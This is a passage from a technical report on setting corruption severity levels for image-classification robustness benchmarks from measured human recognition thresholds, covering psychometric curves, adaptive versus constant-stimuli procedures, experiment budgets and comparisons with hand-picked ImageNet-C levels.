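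At the slope of the invented observer's curve, 6 points of accuracy correspond to 0.06 log10 units and 9 points to 0.08. The slope averaged over all levels would be somewhat shallower, which would raise both figures. The assumed 0.10 is a little cautious for students in a laboratory, but it could be too low for a general population that includes older people and people with poorer screens.

The differences may have causes other than eyesight. Participants had 2.5 seconds to look and two seconds to click on the right icon, and some may have clicked faster or tried harder. Subramanian and colleagues gave people unlimited time, which could be one reason they saw less variation. Some participants may also have discovered tricks that make objects easier to recognize under certain LAION-C distortions, such as half-closing their eyes to blur the tiles of a mosaic.

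The benchmark's overall score for the "best human observer", 55.2%, is the average of the six best scores in the table. Nobody saw more than two distortions, so the average combines scores from at least three people. Each best score is also partly due to luck. Given the variation estimated above, these observers would on average score about 1.5 points lower if they repeated the test with new images.

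A designer matching one corruption with another mostly needs to know whether people agree on which is harder, and here the evidence is more encouraging. In a separate forced-choice experiment, Jang and colleagues measured 50% thresholds for 20 people with two kinds of noise, one that varies independently from pixel to pixel and one with larger, cloudy structures. People needed an average signal share of 0.255 for the first and 0.315 for the second. The paper's test statistic implies that this difference varied between people with a standard deviation of only 0.02, including measurement error. As a ratio of noise to signal, that is about 10%, or 0.04 log10 units.

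A person who does well with one kind of noise tends to do well with the other, so the advantage cancels out when the two are compared. A designer should therefore test the same people on all the corruptions that need to match. If different people judge noise and blur, as happened for most pairs of distortions in LAION-C, differences in their overall ability get mixed up with the difference between the corruptions.

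### A level that a stated share of people pass

At the average threshold, about half of observers do worse than the criterion, which may not be what a designer wants. Engineers who compress images and videos have the same problem, because a setting that the average viewer can't distinguish from the original will still annoy many others. They use the satisfied user ratio, which is the share of people who don't notice a difference at a given setting, and pick the strongest compression that keeps this ratio above a target, often 75%.

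A corruption benchmark can do the same with recognition. An observer "passes" a level if their own midpoint lies at that noise strength or beyond it. If the log thresholds follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s_o$, the level that a share $q$ of people pass is

$$\log_{10}\sigma_q = \mu - s_o\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

The formula also applies to photographs, with $s_b$ in place of $s_o$. It then gives the strength at which a typical observer still recognises a share $q$ of the photographs at least half the time, again ignoring guesses and lapses.

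| Share $q$ | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise SD that this share of observers pass | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Noise SD at which this share of photographs pass | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The noise level has to be about a third lower for nearly all observers to recognise the images, and two-thirds lower for nearly all photographs to be recognisable. A claim that people can recognise the images in a benchmark therefore needs to specify whether it means most people or most photographs.

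Individual thresholds estimated from short sessions vary more than the true thresholds, which biases estimates of such a level. With 40 trials per observer, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.125 instead of 0.10, and the value that 90% of them exceed is 0.22 instead of 0.24. With 10 trials per observer, it would be 0.19. Estimates that a prior has pulled towards the group average vary too little and would put the level at 0.25. A mixed model avoids both errors because it estimates $s_o$ separately from the measurement error. This is a better reason for a designer to use one than any improvement in the estimated average. The 90% level is still less certain than the average, with a standard error of about 0.043 for 20 observers compared with 0.028.

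The share of observers who should be able to pass the level depends on what the benchmark is for. To catch inexcusable failures, nearly everyone should be able to pass, so 90 or 95% is sensible. To show whether a classifier could replace a typical person at some task, the average is the natural choice, provided the observers resemble the people who do that task. If the question is whether the image still contains enough information, one person's success is enough to show that it does, so the best observer sets a lower limit. The information may still be there at levels where everyone fails.

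The choice of population matters even more when it includes people with poor sight, because they can change the shape of the distribution as well as its width. Kim and colleagues used a mixture of two Gaussians for their healthy and amblyopic eyes, and in such a group the 90% level depends heavily on how many of each kind the experimenter recruited. Li and colleagues tested only students with normal or corrected vision and no colour blindness, which is reasonable for a first measurement but excludes many people who drive cars or read X-rays. It would help if designers published the individual answers, or at least the mean and standard deviation for each group of observers, so that others could recalculate the levels for a different population or a different share.

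## The cost of measuring thresholds

So far, this report has assumed 20 observers with 40 trials each as a plausible size for the experiment. Whether a designer can afford that for every corruption depends partly on the procedure, because the method of constant stimuli usually needs more trials than an adaptive rule to locate a threshold equally well. Paying the observers costs only a few hundred euros for all 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C, and the preparation probably costs more.

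### Trials needed for equal precision

In the running example, 40 trials at the midpoint give a standard error of 0.075 log10 units, provided the experimenter knows the spread. Suppose the experimenter uses constant stimuli instead and divides the trials equally among five noise strengths, at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 spreads from the midpoint. The information per trial at these strengths is 0.27, 2.54, 4.47, 2.66 and 0.31, which averages 2.05. Matching the 40 trials then takes

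$$n = 40 \times \frac{4.47}{2.05} = 87$$

trials. The two outermost strengths use up two-fifths of them and supply about 6% of the information.

The figure of 40 trials is slightly too low for adaptive procedures, because it assumes that every trial is at the midpoint, which isn't known in advance. Once the simple staircase with steps of 0.2 has settled, it runs a third of its trials at the midpoint and nearly half one step away. It then collects 80% of the maximum information, so it needs 50 trials, plus the few it takes to settle.

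The outer strengths protect against a bad guess of the midpoint. The next table gives the number of constant-stimuli trials that match 40 trials at the midpoint when the experimenter centres the range on noise that is too mild. The wide range is the one above, and the narrow range has five evenly spaced strengths from −1 to 1 spreads.

| Error in the centre of the range | None | Factor of 2.2 | Factor of 4.7 | Factor of 10 |
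|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with the wide range | 87 | 90 | 120 | 300 |
| Trials with the narrow range | 51 | 71 | 211 | 2,500 |

After a good pilot, the method of constant stimuli over a narrow range needs hardly more trials than a staircase. The method is useless if the pilot was bad, whereas a staircase that starts at a corruption level ten times too mild still reaches the midpoint in only about seven trials.

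The gap also narrows if the designer wants the slope, which 40 trials at the midpoint can't measure. The 87 trials over the wide range estimate the spread with a standard error of 0.087, about a quarter of its value. Matching them on both midpoint and spread takes at least 59 trials, half at a noise SD of 0.16 and half at 0.61, so the ratio drops from 2.2 to 1.5. Both plans treat the lapse rate as known. An adaptive rule such as psi should come close to this in theory, but Paire and colleagues got curves that were too steep from 64 trials of QUEST+, so an adaptive rule may not save as many trials in practice.

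### Simulated observers and real ones

Adaptive procedures have a larger advantage in published simulations. Watson and Fitzhugh (1990), in *The method of constant stimuli is inefficient*, simulated a two-way task in which the experimenter's first guess at the threshold was typically off by a factor of two. They tried six spacings for five constant strengths, and a factor of about 1.6 between neighbouring strengths worked best. Even with that spacing, 60 constant-stimuli trials gave no more precision than about 17 QUEST trials. Constant stimuli were 20 to 40% as efficient as QUEST, depending on the length of the run. A staircase with the two-correct rule was about half as efficient as QUEST when they fitted a curve to the answers, and little better than constant stimuli when they averaged the last four reversals.

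The paper replied to Simpson, who had claimed in 1988 that the method of constant stimuli was as efficient as adaptive methods. His simulated experimenter always chose a test range that contained the true threshold. Watson and Fitzhugh objected that real experimenters cannot be sure of doing this, and they seem clearly right.

The simulation favours QUEST, though, because the simulated observer had exactly the slope and lapse rate that QUEST assumed, and there was no pilot. The slope also matters for photographs, whose curve is steep, with a spread of about 0.16 log10 units. A guess that is off by a factor of two therefore misses by nearly two spreads. For the simulated observer, the same error is less than one spread, and the wide range in the table above has almost no disadvantage.

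A benchmark designer can also improve the range of corruption strengths during the experiment. If observers' thresholds differ by only about 0.10 log10 units, the first few people's results show where to put the strengths for everyone else. Later observers could use the narrow range, which takes about 51 trials per corruption.

The advantage of adaptive procedures is harder to find in experiments with real people. In *The step method*, Simpson (1989) introduced an adaptive procedure that beat constant stimuli in simulations of fewer than 40 trials. But when people judged numbers of dots, he found no difference in bias or efficiency between it, constant stimuli and an older adaptive method. *The Effects of Psychophysical Methods on Spectral and Spatial TOJ Thresholds* compared two groups of people who judged which of two stimuli came first. The average threshold was 62.9 milliseconds with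 an adaptive procedure and 63.5 with constant stimuli, and the scatter was similar. That scatter includes real differences between people, so it is weak evidence about efficiency. However, the researchers had to exclude four people in the constant-stimuli group who never reached the 75% criterion at any tested interval. A fixed range that is too short therefore wastes trials and excludes the observers with the poorest thresholds.

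Different procedures can also give different thresholds. *Validation of a Bayesian Adaptive Estimation Technique in the Stop-Signal Task* measured how late a stop signal can come before people fail to cancel a response. Two psi runs of 40 trials gave averages of 136 and 139 milliseconds, not significantly different from the 141 with constant stimuli, while a stepwise staircase gave 128. In *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, a staircase with catch trials gave a mean contrast threshold of 33 on the screen's RGB scale and an ordinary staircase gave 44, with constant stimuli in between. A designer who measured noise with one procedure and blur with another might mistake such a gap for a difference between the corruptions. Using the same procedure for every corruption is probably better than using the most efficient one for each.

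The task can matter more than the procedure. For the invented observer, one 16-way trial was worth about three two-way trials. *Statistical properties of forced-choice psychometric functions* (McKee, Klein and Teller, 1985) found that two-way thresholds from constant stimuli are about twice as variable as yes/no ones. In the simulations for *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, 20 two-way trials gave a less accurate threshold than six yes/no trials. The 16-way task avoids most of this loss of precision without letting the observer's caution affect the threshold, as it can in a yes/no task.

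### A budget for 15 corruptions

Suppose 20 observers each judge all 15 corruptions. The table uses the 4.5 seconds that Li and colleagues allowed for viewing and answering, and the base rate of 12 euros an hour that they paid participants.

| | Adaptive | Constant stimuli, wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per observer and corruption | 40 | 87 |
| Trials in total | 12,000 | 26,100 |
| Hours at 4.5 seconds a trial | 15 | 33 |
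| Base pay in euros | 180 | 390 |

With the running example's numbers, either plan gives a standard error of 0.028 log10 units per corruption, or about 7% in noise SD. The adaptive plan is about as large as Li and colleagues' experiment, so a single research group can manage it.

Subramanian and colleagues paid participants in their online experiment 20 dollars for 1,100 trials. At that rate, the adaptive plan would cost about 220 dollars and constant stimuli 475. These figures agree with the estimates above partly by coincidence, because their participants answered faster, at about 3.3 seconds a trial, but earned more per hour.

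Neither sum covers the whole session. Li and colleagues began with a ten-minute warm-up, let people rest as long as they liked between blocks, and paid a bonus of 0.50 for each block above a set score. They also lost one of their 20 recruits, who reported extreme tiredness. If the adaptive session includes 45 minutes of trials, ten of practice and 15 of breaks and instructions, 21 recruits cost about 290 euros before bonuses. Constant stimuli require 98 minutes of trials per person, which probably means two sessions and roughly twice the pay.

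Practice time also reduces the advantage of very short sessions. Testing 80 people with ten trials each per corruption gives a standard error of 0.020, the same as testing 40 people with 40 trials each. The first plan needs half as many trials, but including practice it takes 28 hours and the second takes 37, so it saves only about a quarter of the time.

Several other costs don't depend much on the number of trials:

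- Ethics approval, consent forms and safe storage of personal data. Both research groups had approval from a review board.
- Recruitment and screening for eyesight and, if colour matters, colour blindness.
- A dark room, a calibrated monitor and somebody to supervise. Li and colleagues used another researcher's psychophysics laboratory.
- Programming, piloting and data analysis.
- Photographs that the observers haven't seen and that clearly belong to one category.

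The time needed to filter the photographs is easy to underestimate. Li and colleagues sorted 285 ImageNet classes into 16 categories and removed by hand any photographs that also showed an object from another category. They kept 273 photographs per category, or 4,368 in all. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs per class, so these classes supply 14,250 candidates. Looking at each for five seconds would take about 20 hours, longer than all the adaptive trials combined.

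Clean photographs add little to the total, because one set of 40 per observer can serve all 15 corruptions. This adds 800 trials and an hour of pay.

### Laboratory or browser

In the laboratory, the experimenter knows what reached the observer's eyes. Li and colleagues fixed the viewing distance at 65 centimetres, so each image covered 5 degrees of the visual field. An observer at home who leans in to half that distance sees the image at 10 degrees, with noise grains and blur disks twice as large. Uncontrolled viewing affects brightness and contrast corruptions even more, because the observer's screen settings change the same properties that the corruption does, so the measured threshold includes the effect of the screen. A designer may want that for a benchmark about everyday viewing, but other groups would find the threshold hard to reproduce.

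Online data collection relies on large numbers of participants. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) collected about 120,000 answers from 7,718 people on Mechanical Turk. That is only about 16 answers per person, across 14 corruptions, so the data can describe the group's curve but not any one person's threshold.

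Remote participants also need more checking. Shen and colleagues used qualification tests and sanity checks to filter out spammers and people who had misunderstood the task. If a quarter of the participants failed such a test, the designer would need to recruit 27 people to keep 20, and would normally have to pay the other seven. Careless participants do more harm in an adaptive run, because a few random clicks at the start send the later trials to the wrong strengths.

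*jsQUEST* can do the calculations for an adaptive rule in a browser, but supplying the images is harder. With constant stimuli, the designer can prepare one file per trial in advance. An adaptive rule may select any strength, so the browser must either corrupt the photograph itself or choose from versions prepared earlier. Corrupting photographs in the browser means rewriting the benchmark's Python code in JavaScript, and a slightly different blur or JPEG encoder would produce a threshold for the wrong corruption. Using prepared versions is safer, and 4,200 files are enough if each of an observer's 600 photographs is reserved for one corruption and the staircase uses seven strengths.

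A fixed number of trials is also simpler than a stopping rule based on precision, because participants spend about the same time and get the same pay. (QUEST's demonstration program uses 40 trials.) The method of constant stimuli fixes the number of trials by design. *Olfactory Thresholds of the U.S. Population of Home-Dwelling Older Adults* calls it considerably easier to administer than a staircase, which in smell testing can take 20 minutes and require a trained interviewer. It also cites similar retest reliabilities for the two methods, 0.79 for constant stimuli and 0.82 for the staircase. For a first online experiment, a short pilot followed by constant stimuli over a fairly narrow range seems the sensible choice, even if it requires some extra trials.

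### Reusing human data across corruptions

Shen and colleagues propose to save money by measuring fewer corruptions. They plotted human accuracy against $\Delta_v$, Hu and colleagues' measure of visual change, and compared the curves. The curves did not differ significantly among four types of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform) or among five types of blur (defocus, glass, Gaussian, median and one named "Blur"). Motion blur did not fit the blur group. If one curve can represent each group, seven experiments are enough instead of 14.

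They also suggest a quick test of whether two corruptions belong together. People look at corrupted images and say whether the same corruption produced them. If they do no better than chance, the designer reuses the existing curve. Shen and colleagues report that this takes 5 minutes, compared with about 5.55 hours for a full experiment with 2,000 images and five people per image. (The longer figure corresponds to 10,000 answers at two seconds each.)

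A designer who needs only a threshold would save much less, because measuring one corruption with 20 observers and 40 trials each takes one hour in total and costs 12 euros. Three of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C belong to the noise group and two to the blur group, so measuring one type per group and reusing its threshold for the others would save three of the 15 measurements. Testing all 105 pairs at 5 minutes each would take almost nine hours, so the quick test makes sense only for pairs that already look alike.

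Shen and colleagues treat two curves as interchangeable when their 83% confidence intervals overlap, and two corruptions as indistinguishable when a binomial test fails to show that people did better than guessing. Smaller samples make both rules more likely to miss a real difference. If people can tell two corruptions apart 65% of the time, a binomial test on 20 answers would miss this about three times out of four. An equivalence margin would be safer, as it was for the human-tolerated range.

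The designer would start from the $\Delta_v$ at the Gaussian noise threshold and calculate which shot noise setting produces the same average $\Delta_v$, which needs only computer time. But for noise, human accuracy drops mostly between a $\Delta_v$ of 0.8 and 1, so even if the curves for the two noise types are similar, a small difference between them could correspond to a large difference in noise strength. A few trials at the calculated setting would show whether people reach the expected accuracy there.

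Shen and colleagues admit several limits. They call the quick test naive and say it depends heavily on participants' opinions, so they would prefer people with normal eyesight and some knowledge of image corruptions. The test also misses pairs of corruptions that look different but impair recognition equally. The $\Delta_v$ scale works only for corruptions of pixel values, so it excludes geometric changes and therefore probably elastic distortion. The saving applies only to human data. A benchmark still has to test networks on both uniform and Gaussian noise, because most of the networks they tested came closer to human performance with uniform noise.

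### When to measure again

Human thresholds usually have to be measured again when the images or the task change, but not when only the classifier does. Resolution is the clearest case. If people recognise objects from details much larger than a pixel, they in effect average the noise over many pixels, and an image with fewer pixels gives them less to average. Going from 224 to 64 pixels across would then lower the threshold SD by a factor of 3.5, but the settings in YAMLE are only 1.5 to 2.1 times lower for the small images. The averaging argument is too crude to show which factor is right, though it could help centre the range of noise levels to test in a new measurement.

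New code can matter just as much, as the two versions of "Gaussian Blur" showed. The designer can first run the old and new code on the same photographs. If the outputs are identical, the old thresholds still apply. If the corruption uses random noise, the pixels will differ, but the noise distribution and the clipping should be the same.

The threshold can change with a different image set, a new list of categories, a shorter display time or another population of observers. Comparing files won't show by how much, but the designer can run a small check by testing twenty people for ten trials each at the old threshold, which takes 15 minutes in total. Allowing for the uncertainty of the original measurement, this is enough to detect a shift of about 25% or more in noise SD. If accuracy is still near 50%, the designer can keep the old level, at least for uses where a smaller error doesn't matter.

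## Turning thresholds into severity levels, and how they compare with hand-picked ones

To set a severity level, the designer picks an accuracy and uses each corruption's fitted curve to find the noise SD or blur radius at which people reach it. It is harder to decide whether human accuracy is the right thing to equalise, and whether the resulting levels improve enough on hand-picked ones to justify the extra work.

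### From curves to levels

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a target accuracy for each level. In the 16-way task, 85, 70, 50, 30 and 15% cover most of the curve without touching its ceiling or floor.
2. Invert each corruption's fitted curve at those accuracies, using the threshold formula.
3. Freeze the resulting strengths, the code version and the random seeds before testing any classifier, so that nobody can adjust the levels to suit a favourite.
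4. Show the frozen levels to new observers on new photographs, and check that their accuracy is close to the targets.

Take the noise curve from the running example and an invented defocus blur with the same floor and ceiling. The blur has its midpoint at a log10 radius of 0.80 (6.3 pixels) and a spread of 0.17, slightly more than the blur curve used earlier. For level 1, the fraction in the formula is $(0.85 - 0.0625)/0.8875 = 0.887$, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.887) = 1.21$. The two strengths are then

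$$\log_{10}\sigma = -0.50 - 0.335 \times 1.21 = -0.906, \qquad \log_{10} r = 0.80 - 0.17 \times 1.21 = 0.594$$

or a noise SD of 0.12 and a blur radius of 3.9 pixels. The other levels follow in the same way.

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | 85% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Share of the way from floor to ceiling | 89% | 72% | 49% | 27% | 10% |
| Noise SD | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
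| Blur radius in pixels | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 10.5 |

The designer should publish the second row as well as the first, because the ceiling differs between experiments. These accuracies are also averages over photographs, some of which are still easy at level 4 while others are already too hard at level 2.

The level 5 noise SD of 0.86 is outside the tested range, since the strongest noise in the constant-stimuli example had an SD of 0.79. The level 5 value therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve. At level 5, clipping turns more than half of mid-grey pixels pure black or white, so the curve might well change shape there. The designer should test a stronger condition, such as an SD of 1.26, before relying on this level.

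Sampling error is a smaller problem. The curve fitted to the 280 invented trials would have put the levels at 0.13, 0.20, 0.32, 0.50 and 0.82, within about 4% of the true ones. With 20 observers and 87 trials each over the wide range, the standard error in noise SD is about 7% at level 3 and 9% at levels 1 and 5, because errors in the spread also affect those levels.

Rounding the radii does little harm. If the software accepts only whole numbers, radii of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 give predicted accuracies of 84, 70, 55, 30 and 17%. Publishing those figures is better than claiming the original targets.

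If 20 new people each judged ten new photographs per level, the final check would measure accuracy at level 3 to within about 8 percentage points. That is too imprecise to guide fine adjustments, but it would reveal a curve with the wrong shape or a benchmark whose blur code differs from the experiment's. If the check fails and the designer changes the levels, the new levels need a new check.

### What a single matched point leaves unequal

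To save time, a designer might measure only the 50% thresholds and then use the same ratios between levels for blur as for noise. The next table shows the scores the invented observer would get at those levels.

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with noise | 85% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Blur radius with the noise ratios | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 10 | 17 |
| Accuracy with blur | 94% | 84% | 50% | 16% | 7% |

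As in the earlier example, blur is too easy at the mild end and too hard at the severe end. Both corruptions average 50% over the five levels, so a designer who compared only the averages would not notice the mismatch.

Matching all five levels fixes this for people but creates an imbalance for networks. The matched noise levels span a factor of 6.9 in strength and the blur levels only 2.7, because human accuracy falls more steeply with blur. Suppose a network has curves of the same shape as people's but reaches each accuracy at half the strength. At the matched levels it would average 29% with noise and 14% with blur, so it would look much worse at blur even though its thresholds are half the human ones for both. It therefore makes sense to report the ratio of the network's threshold to the human one alongside accuracy, and finding the network's threshold takes only computing time.

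### What AlexNet would still be for

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by AlexNet's because some corruption types are harder than others. With levels matched on human accuracy, people make errors of 15, 30, 50, 70 and 85% on every type, which add up to 2.5. A corruption error with people as the baseline would be

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{1}{2.5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}$$

The divisor is the same for all types, so it rescales the scores without changing any ranking. The designer could drop it and report the plain average error, provided that networks are tested on the same 16-way classification task as the observers.

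Continuing to divide by AlexNet's error would slightly distort such a benchmark. If AlexNet's average error were 60% on one type and 90% on another, cutting a network's average error by 10 points would lower its corruption error by 17 points on the first type and 11 on the second. That difference would reflect AlexNet's weaknesses, since people find both types equally hard. Listing AlexNet in the results table would still help readers relate new scores to old ones.

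Shen and colleagues also consider people as the baseline for the corruption error, but object that a single ratio can't show where a network beats people. A network that scores 80, 60, 50, 40 and 20% at the five levels is worse than people at the mild end and better at the severe end, yet its corruption error relative to them is exactly 1. They propose two measures instead. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) is 1 minus the total human lead as a share of total human accuracy. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) is the network's total lead as a share of its own total accuracy. Over the five levels in this example, the HMRI is $1 - 15/250 = 0.94$ and the MRSI is $15/250 = 0.06$, so the two leads no longer cancel out. Publishing accuracy at each level would show the same thing more directly, but would take five numbers per corruption type.

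### Sampling strengths continuously

Shen and colleagues draw the corruption's parameter at random from its whole range for each image, instead of using fixed levels. They then calculate $\Delta_v$, the measure of visual change based on visual information fidelity. They plot accuracy against $\Delta_v$, smooth the points, and use the area under the curve as the score. This area is the average accuracy when every degree of visual change from 0 to 1 counts equally.

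The test sets were compared with ImageNet-C on the nine corruption types that both contain. The $\Delta_v$ scale was divided into 40 intervals, and an interval counted as covered if it contained at least 20 images.

| Share of the visual-change scale covered | ImageNet-C | Continuous sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 54% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 46% | 59% |
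| Frost | 44% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Impulse noise | 38% | 64% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 33% | 95% |

ImageNet-C has five times as many images per corruption type, so its gaps come from the five chosen strengths rather than from too few images. Continuous sampling also misses much of the scale for shot and impulse noise, because even small parameter values in the sampled range change the image a lot. Shen and colleagues suggest a remedy similar to the inversion above: fit a curve relating the parameter to $\Delta_v$, choose evenly spaced values of $\Delta_v$, read off the parameters, and repeat until the coverage is good enough. They decided against it because of the computing time.

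The choice of strengths changed some rankings. For Gaussian noise, two versions of a network called NoisyMix had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the newer one did better under continuous sampling. SIN, which was trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, did better than the related SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C but worse under continuous sampling. Shen and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet-C having almost no Gaussian noise images with a $\Delta_v$ below 0.5. That seems right, since SIN_IN_IN was also trained on ordinary photographs, which should help most on images that are nearly clean.

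The continuous ranking may not be the correct one. Human accuracy under noise hardly drops until $\Delta_v$ reaches about 0.8, so a uniform average mostly reflects images that people find easy. Levels set at human accuracies from 85% down to 15% would almost all fall in the last fifth of the scale. For noise, a benchmark built on human thresholds would therefore resemble ImageNet-C more than continuous sampling, and it would miss the same failures on mildly noisy images. To catch these, a designer could add a level where human performance has not measurably dropped, such as the SD of 0.093 that a 5-point margin gave in the running example.

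How networks compare with people also depends on which corruption strengths are tested. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range of Gaussian noise, but the three best exceeded it once $\Delta_v$ passed 0.85. On a benchmark with only the heaviest noise, those three would have scored higher than people. The people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and a longer look might have reduced the networks' lead.

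### Levels tuned first and measured afterwards

The levels of LAION-C come closer to the procedure above, although Li and colleagues did not fit psychometric functions to set them. They wanted accuracy to decline gradually from near-perfect to chance across the levels, and tuned the strongest level until either people or ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, was guessing. The main experiment then measured human accuracy at these levels, with 19 observers and 11,400 trials.

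Because the rule accepts failure by people *or* by a network, it doesn't make the distortions equally hard for people. The average observer scored 29% on stickers and 71% on glitched images, whereas levels matched on human accuracy would have given about the same score on both. This affects the paper's headline result, which is that the best networks now match or outperform the best observers. Here are the two highest-scoring networks, both from the EVA family of large vision transformers, next to the best human scores:

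| Accuracy in % | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance checkerboard | Geometric shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| Best observer | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |

EVA-G leads by 12 points on average, but it trails on the first three distortions, where the best observers are ahead by 64 to 58. Matched levels probably wouldn't reverse the result for the luminance checkerboard, where the gap is very large, but the overall average would no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of sticker severity.

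Levels tied to a particular network also go out of date. Li and colleagues say that no model should do well on the hardest levels. But EVA-G averages 97.2% over the five luminance levels, so it must have scored at least 86% on the hardest one, even if it was perfect on the other four. A level tied to human accuracy doesn't change when networks improve, although a stronger network may make it too easy to be useful.

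Li and colleagues also wanted to replace ImageNet-C because its corruptions are no longer new to large networks, which learn from billions of web pictures, many of them already blurred, noisy or badly compressed. Averaged over the networks tested, accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed above or close to 60% at every level. ImageNet-C and its replacement also rank networks somewhat differently. Across 40 networks, the Kendall rank correlation was 0.66, which means that about 83% of pairs came out in the same order on both. A designer who measured human thresholds for ordinary blur would know how hard each level is for people, but would still be testing networks on a corruption they had seen in training.

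### Other ways to calibrate

No published corruption benchmark appears to have set its levels with a staircase or QUEST, though a limited search may have missed one. The closest work is *Learning to Observe* (2019), which used QUEST to measure when people notice that one object in a photograph is too bright or too dark. Observers saw the original and the altered picture side by side and picked the original. The experimenters fitted a Weibull function for each observer and each image, with separate thresholds for brightening and darkening, and averaged over the observers. A benchmark could copy the method directly, but the resulting detection thresholds are much too mild for a test of recognition.

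Image-quality research has severity levels that people helped to calibrate. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tests whether vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can name a distortion and its level. It takes 25 of its 27 distortions from KADID-10k, an image-quality data set whose makers spaced five levels evenly in perceived quality and checked them with ratings from 30 people. The mean rating falls from 4.08 to 3.52, 3.06, 2.50 and 2.01, in steps of 0.46 to 0.56, and for 22 of the 25 distortions it never rises from one level to the next. This is a much better scale than the uneven steps in ImageNet-C. It suits a test of how severe a distortion looks, but a dog in a badly distorted picture may still be easy to recognize. The two distortions that *DistortBench* adds, rotations by 2 to 45 degrees, have hand-picked levels.

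Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025), in *RobustSpring*, used a similarity score instead. Their benchmark tests programs that estimate depth and motion from stereo video. It has only one severity per corruption because a single run over all 20 corruptions can produce 2.1 terabytes of output. They increased each corruption until the image's structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, which is 1 for identical images, fell to about 0.7. For noise they lowered the target to about 0.2, because SSIM reacts more strongly to noise than to blur. This lower target determines how severe noise is relative to the other corruptions, and they chose it empirically to make the damage look comparable.

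They then checked the choice with 14 people, who saw a clean frame and three corrupted versions with SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and picked the most "reasonably" corrupted one. Participants chose the benchmark's setting, 0.7, in 87% of 140 comparisons, well above the 33% expected by chance. But the three options were too far apart to show whether 0.6 or 0.8 would have been better, and the study covered only five of the 20 corruptions. Still, a recognition threshold would be of little use for depth and motion estimation, which don't involve naming objects, so a similarity score with a rough human check may be about as much as the task allows.

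Similarity scores and other image statistics are less convincing for recognition. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's disaster benchmark, smoke and dust had nearly the same contrast but differed greatly in difficulty for one detector. The researchers say they do not use contrast to equalise difficulty across conditions.

A further option is to let networks play the part of the observers. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, needed degraded images that would hurt four vision-language models to a known extent. For each model, they calculated how much of its ability survived:

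$$r = \frac{\text{accuracy on degraded images} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{chance}}$$

This is again the distance from floor to ceiling, with clean accuracy as the ceiling. They picked three levels per task at which the models' median $r$ should be 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They chose the levels using one set of items and ran the experiment on another, much as the fourth step above requires for people.

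Some of the targets could not be reached. The strongest blur on a task with striped shapes left a median $r$ of 0.021 instead of 0.25. For questions about photographs from the GQA data set, the median never fell below 0.562, even when the photograph's longer side was reduced to 5 pixels. The stripes probably needed finer steps, since the researchers chose levels from a list of candidates and did not interpolate between them. A photograph that small contains little beyond coarse colour, so the models may have answered partly from the wording of the questions. Du and colleagues didn't test this. People might do the same, and only a test without any picture would show how well they can guess.

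Calibrating on networks takes few resources, and it suited this experiment, which compared those same four models. It would work less well for a public benchmark, because the levels would be hardest for networks similar to the ones used to set them, and someone would have to recalibrate whenever better networks appeared.

### The case for hand-picked levels

Hand-picked levels require no human trials, and they work for tasks that have no convenient human threshold. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in photographs of crowds, has 23 corruptions at light, moderate and high strength. A threshold experiment would require people to count hundreds of tiny heads repeatedly. The hand-picked strengths are at least in the right order, since the average damage grows from level to level for every corruption. But the size of the increase varies widely. Out-of-focus blur on distant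 parts of the scene worsens the results by 18% at the light level and 182% at the high level, while several other corruptions differ much less between levels.

Anyone can also reproduce hand-picked levels exactly, because they are numbers in a program. Vinaykumar and Kamasani derive every random element from a code computed from the image, the corruption and the severity, so any computer generates exactly the same test images, bit for bit. Threshold-based levels are just as reproducible once the designer fixes them. But another laboratory that repeats the human experiment will get slightly different numbers, and people may argue about which set to use.

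The strongest argument for keeping the old levels is that many results depend on them. Researchers have reported ImageNet-C scores since 2019, and other benchmarks have borrowed its scale. For example, the *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) applies 14 corruptions at levels 1 to 5, with values modelled on ImageNet-C and on Imgaug, a library for altering images. If the levels changed, comparing a new network with an old one would require running both on the new levels, which is easy if the networks have been released but impossible otherwise.

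There is a way to keep the old levels and still benefit from human measurements, which is to publish human accuracy at each of them. The curves are the same as before, and the designer reads them in the other direction. For the two invented curves, the ImageNet-C strengths would give:

| ImageNet-C level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with Gaussian noise | 92% | 86% | 74% | 60% | 42% |
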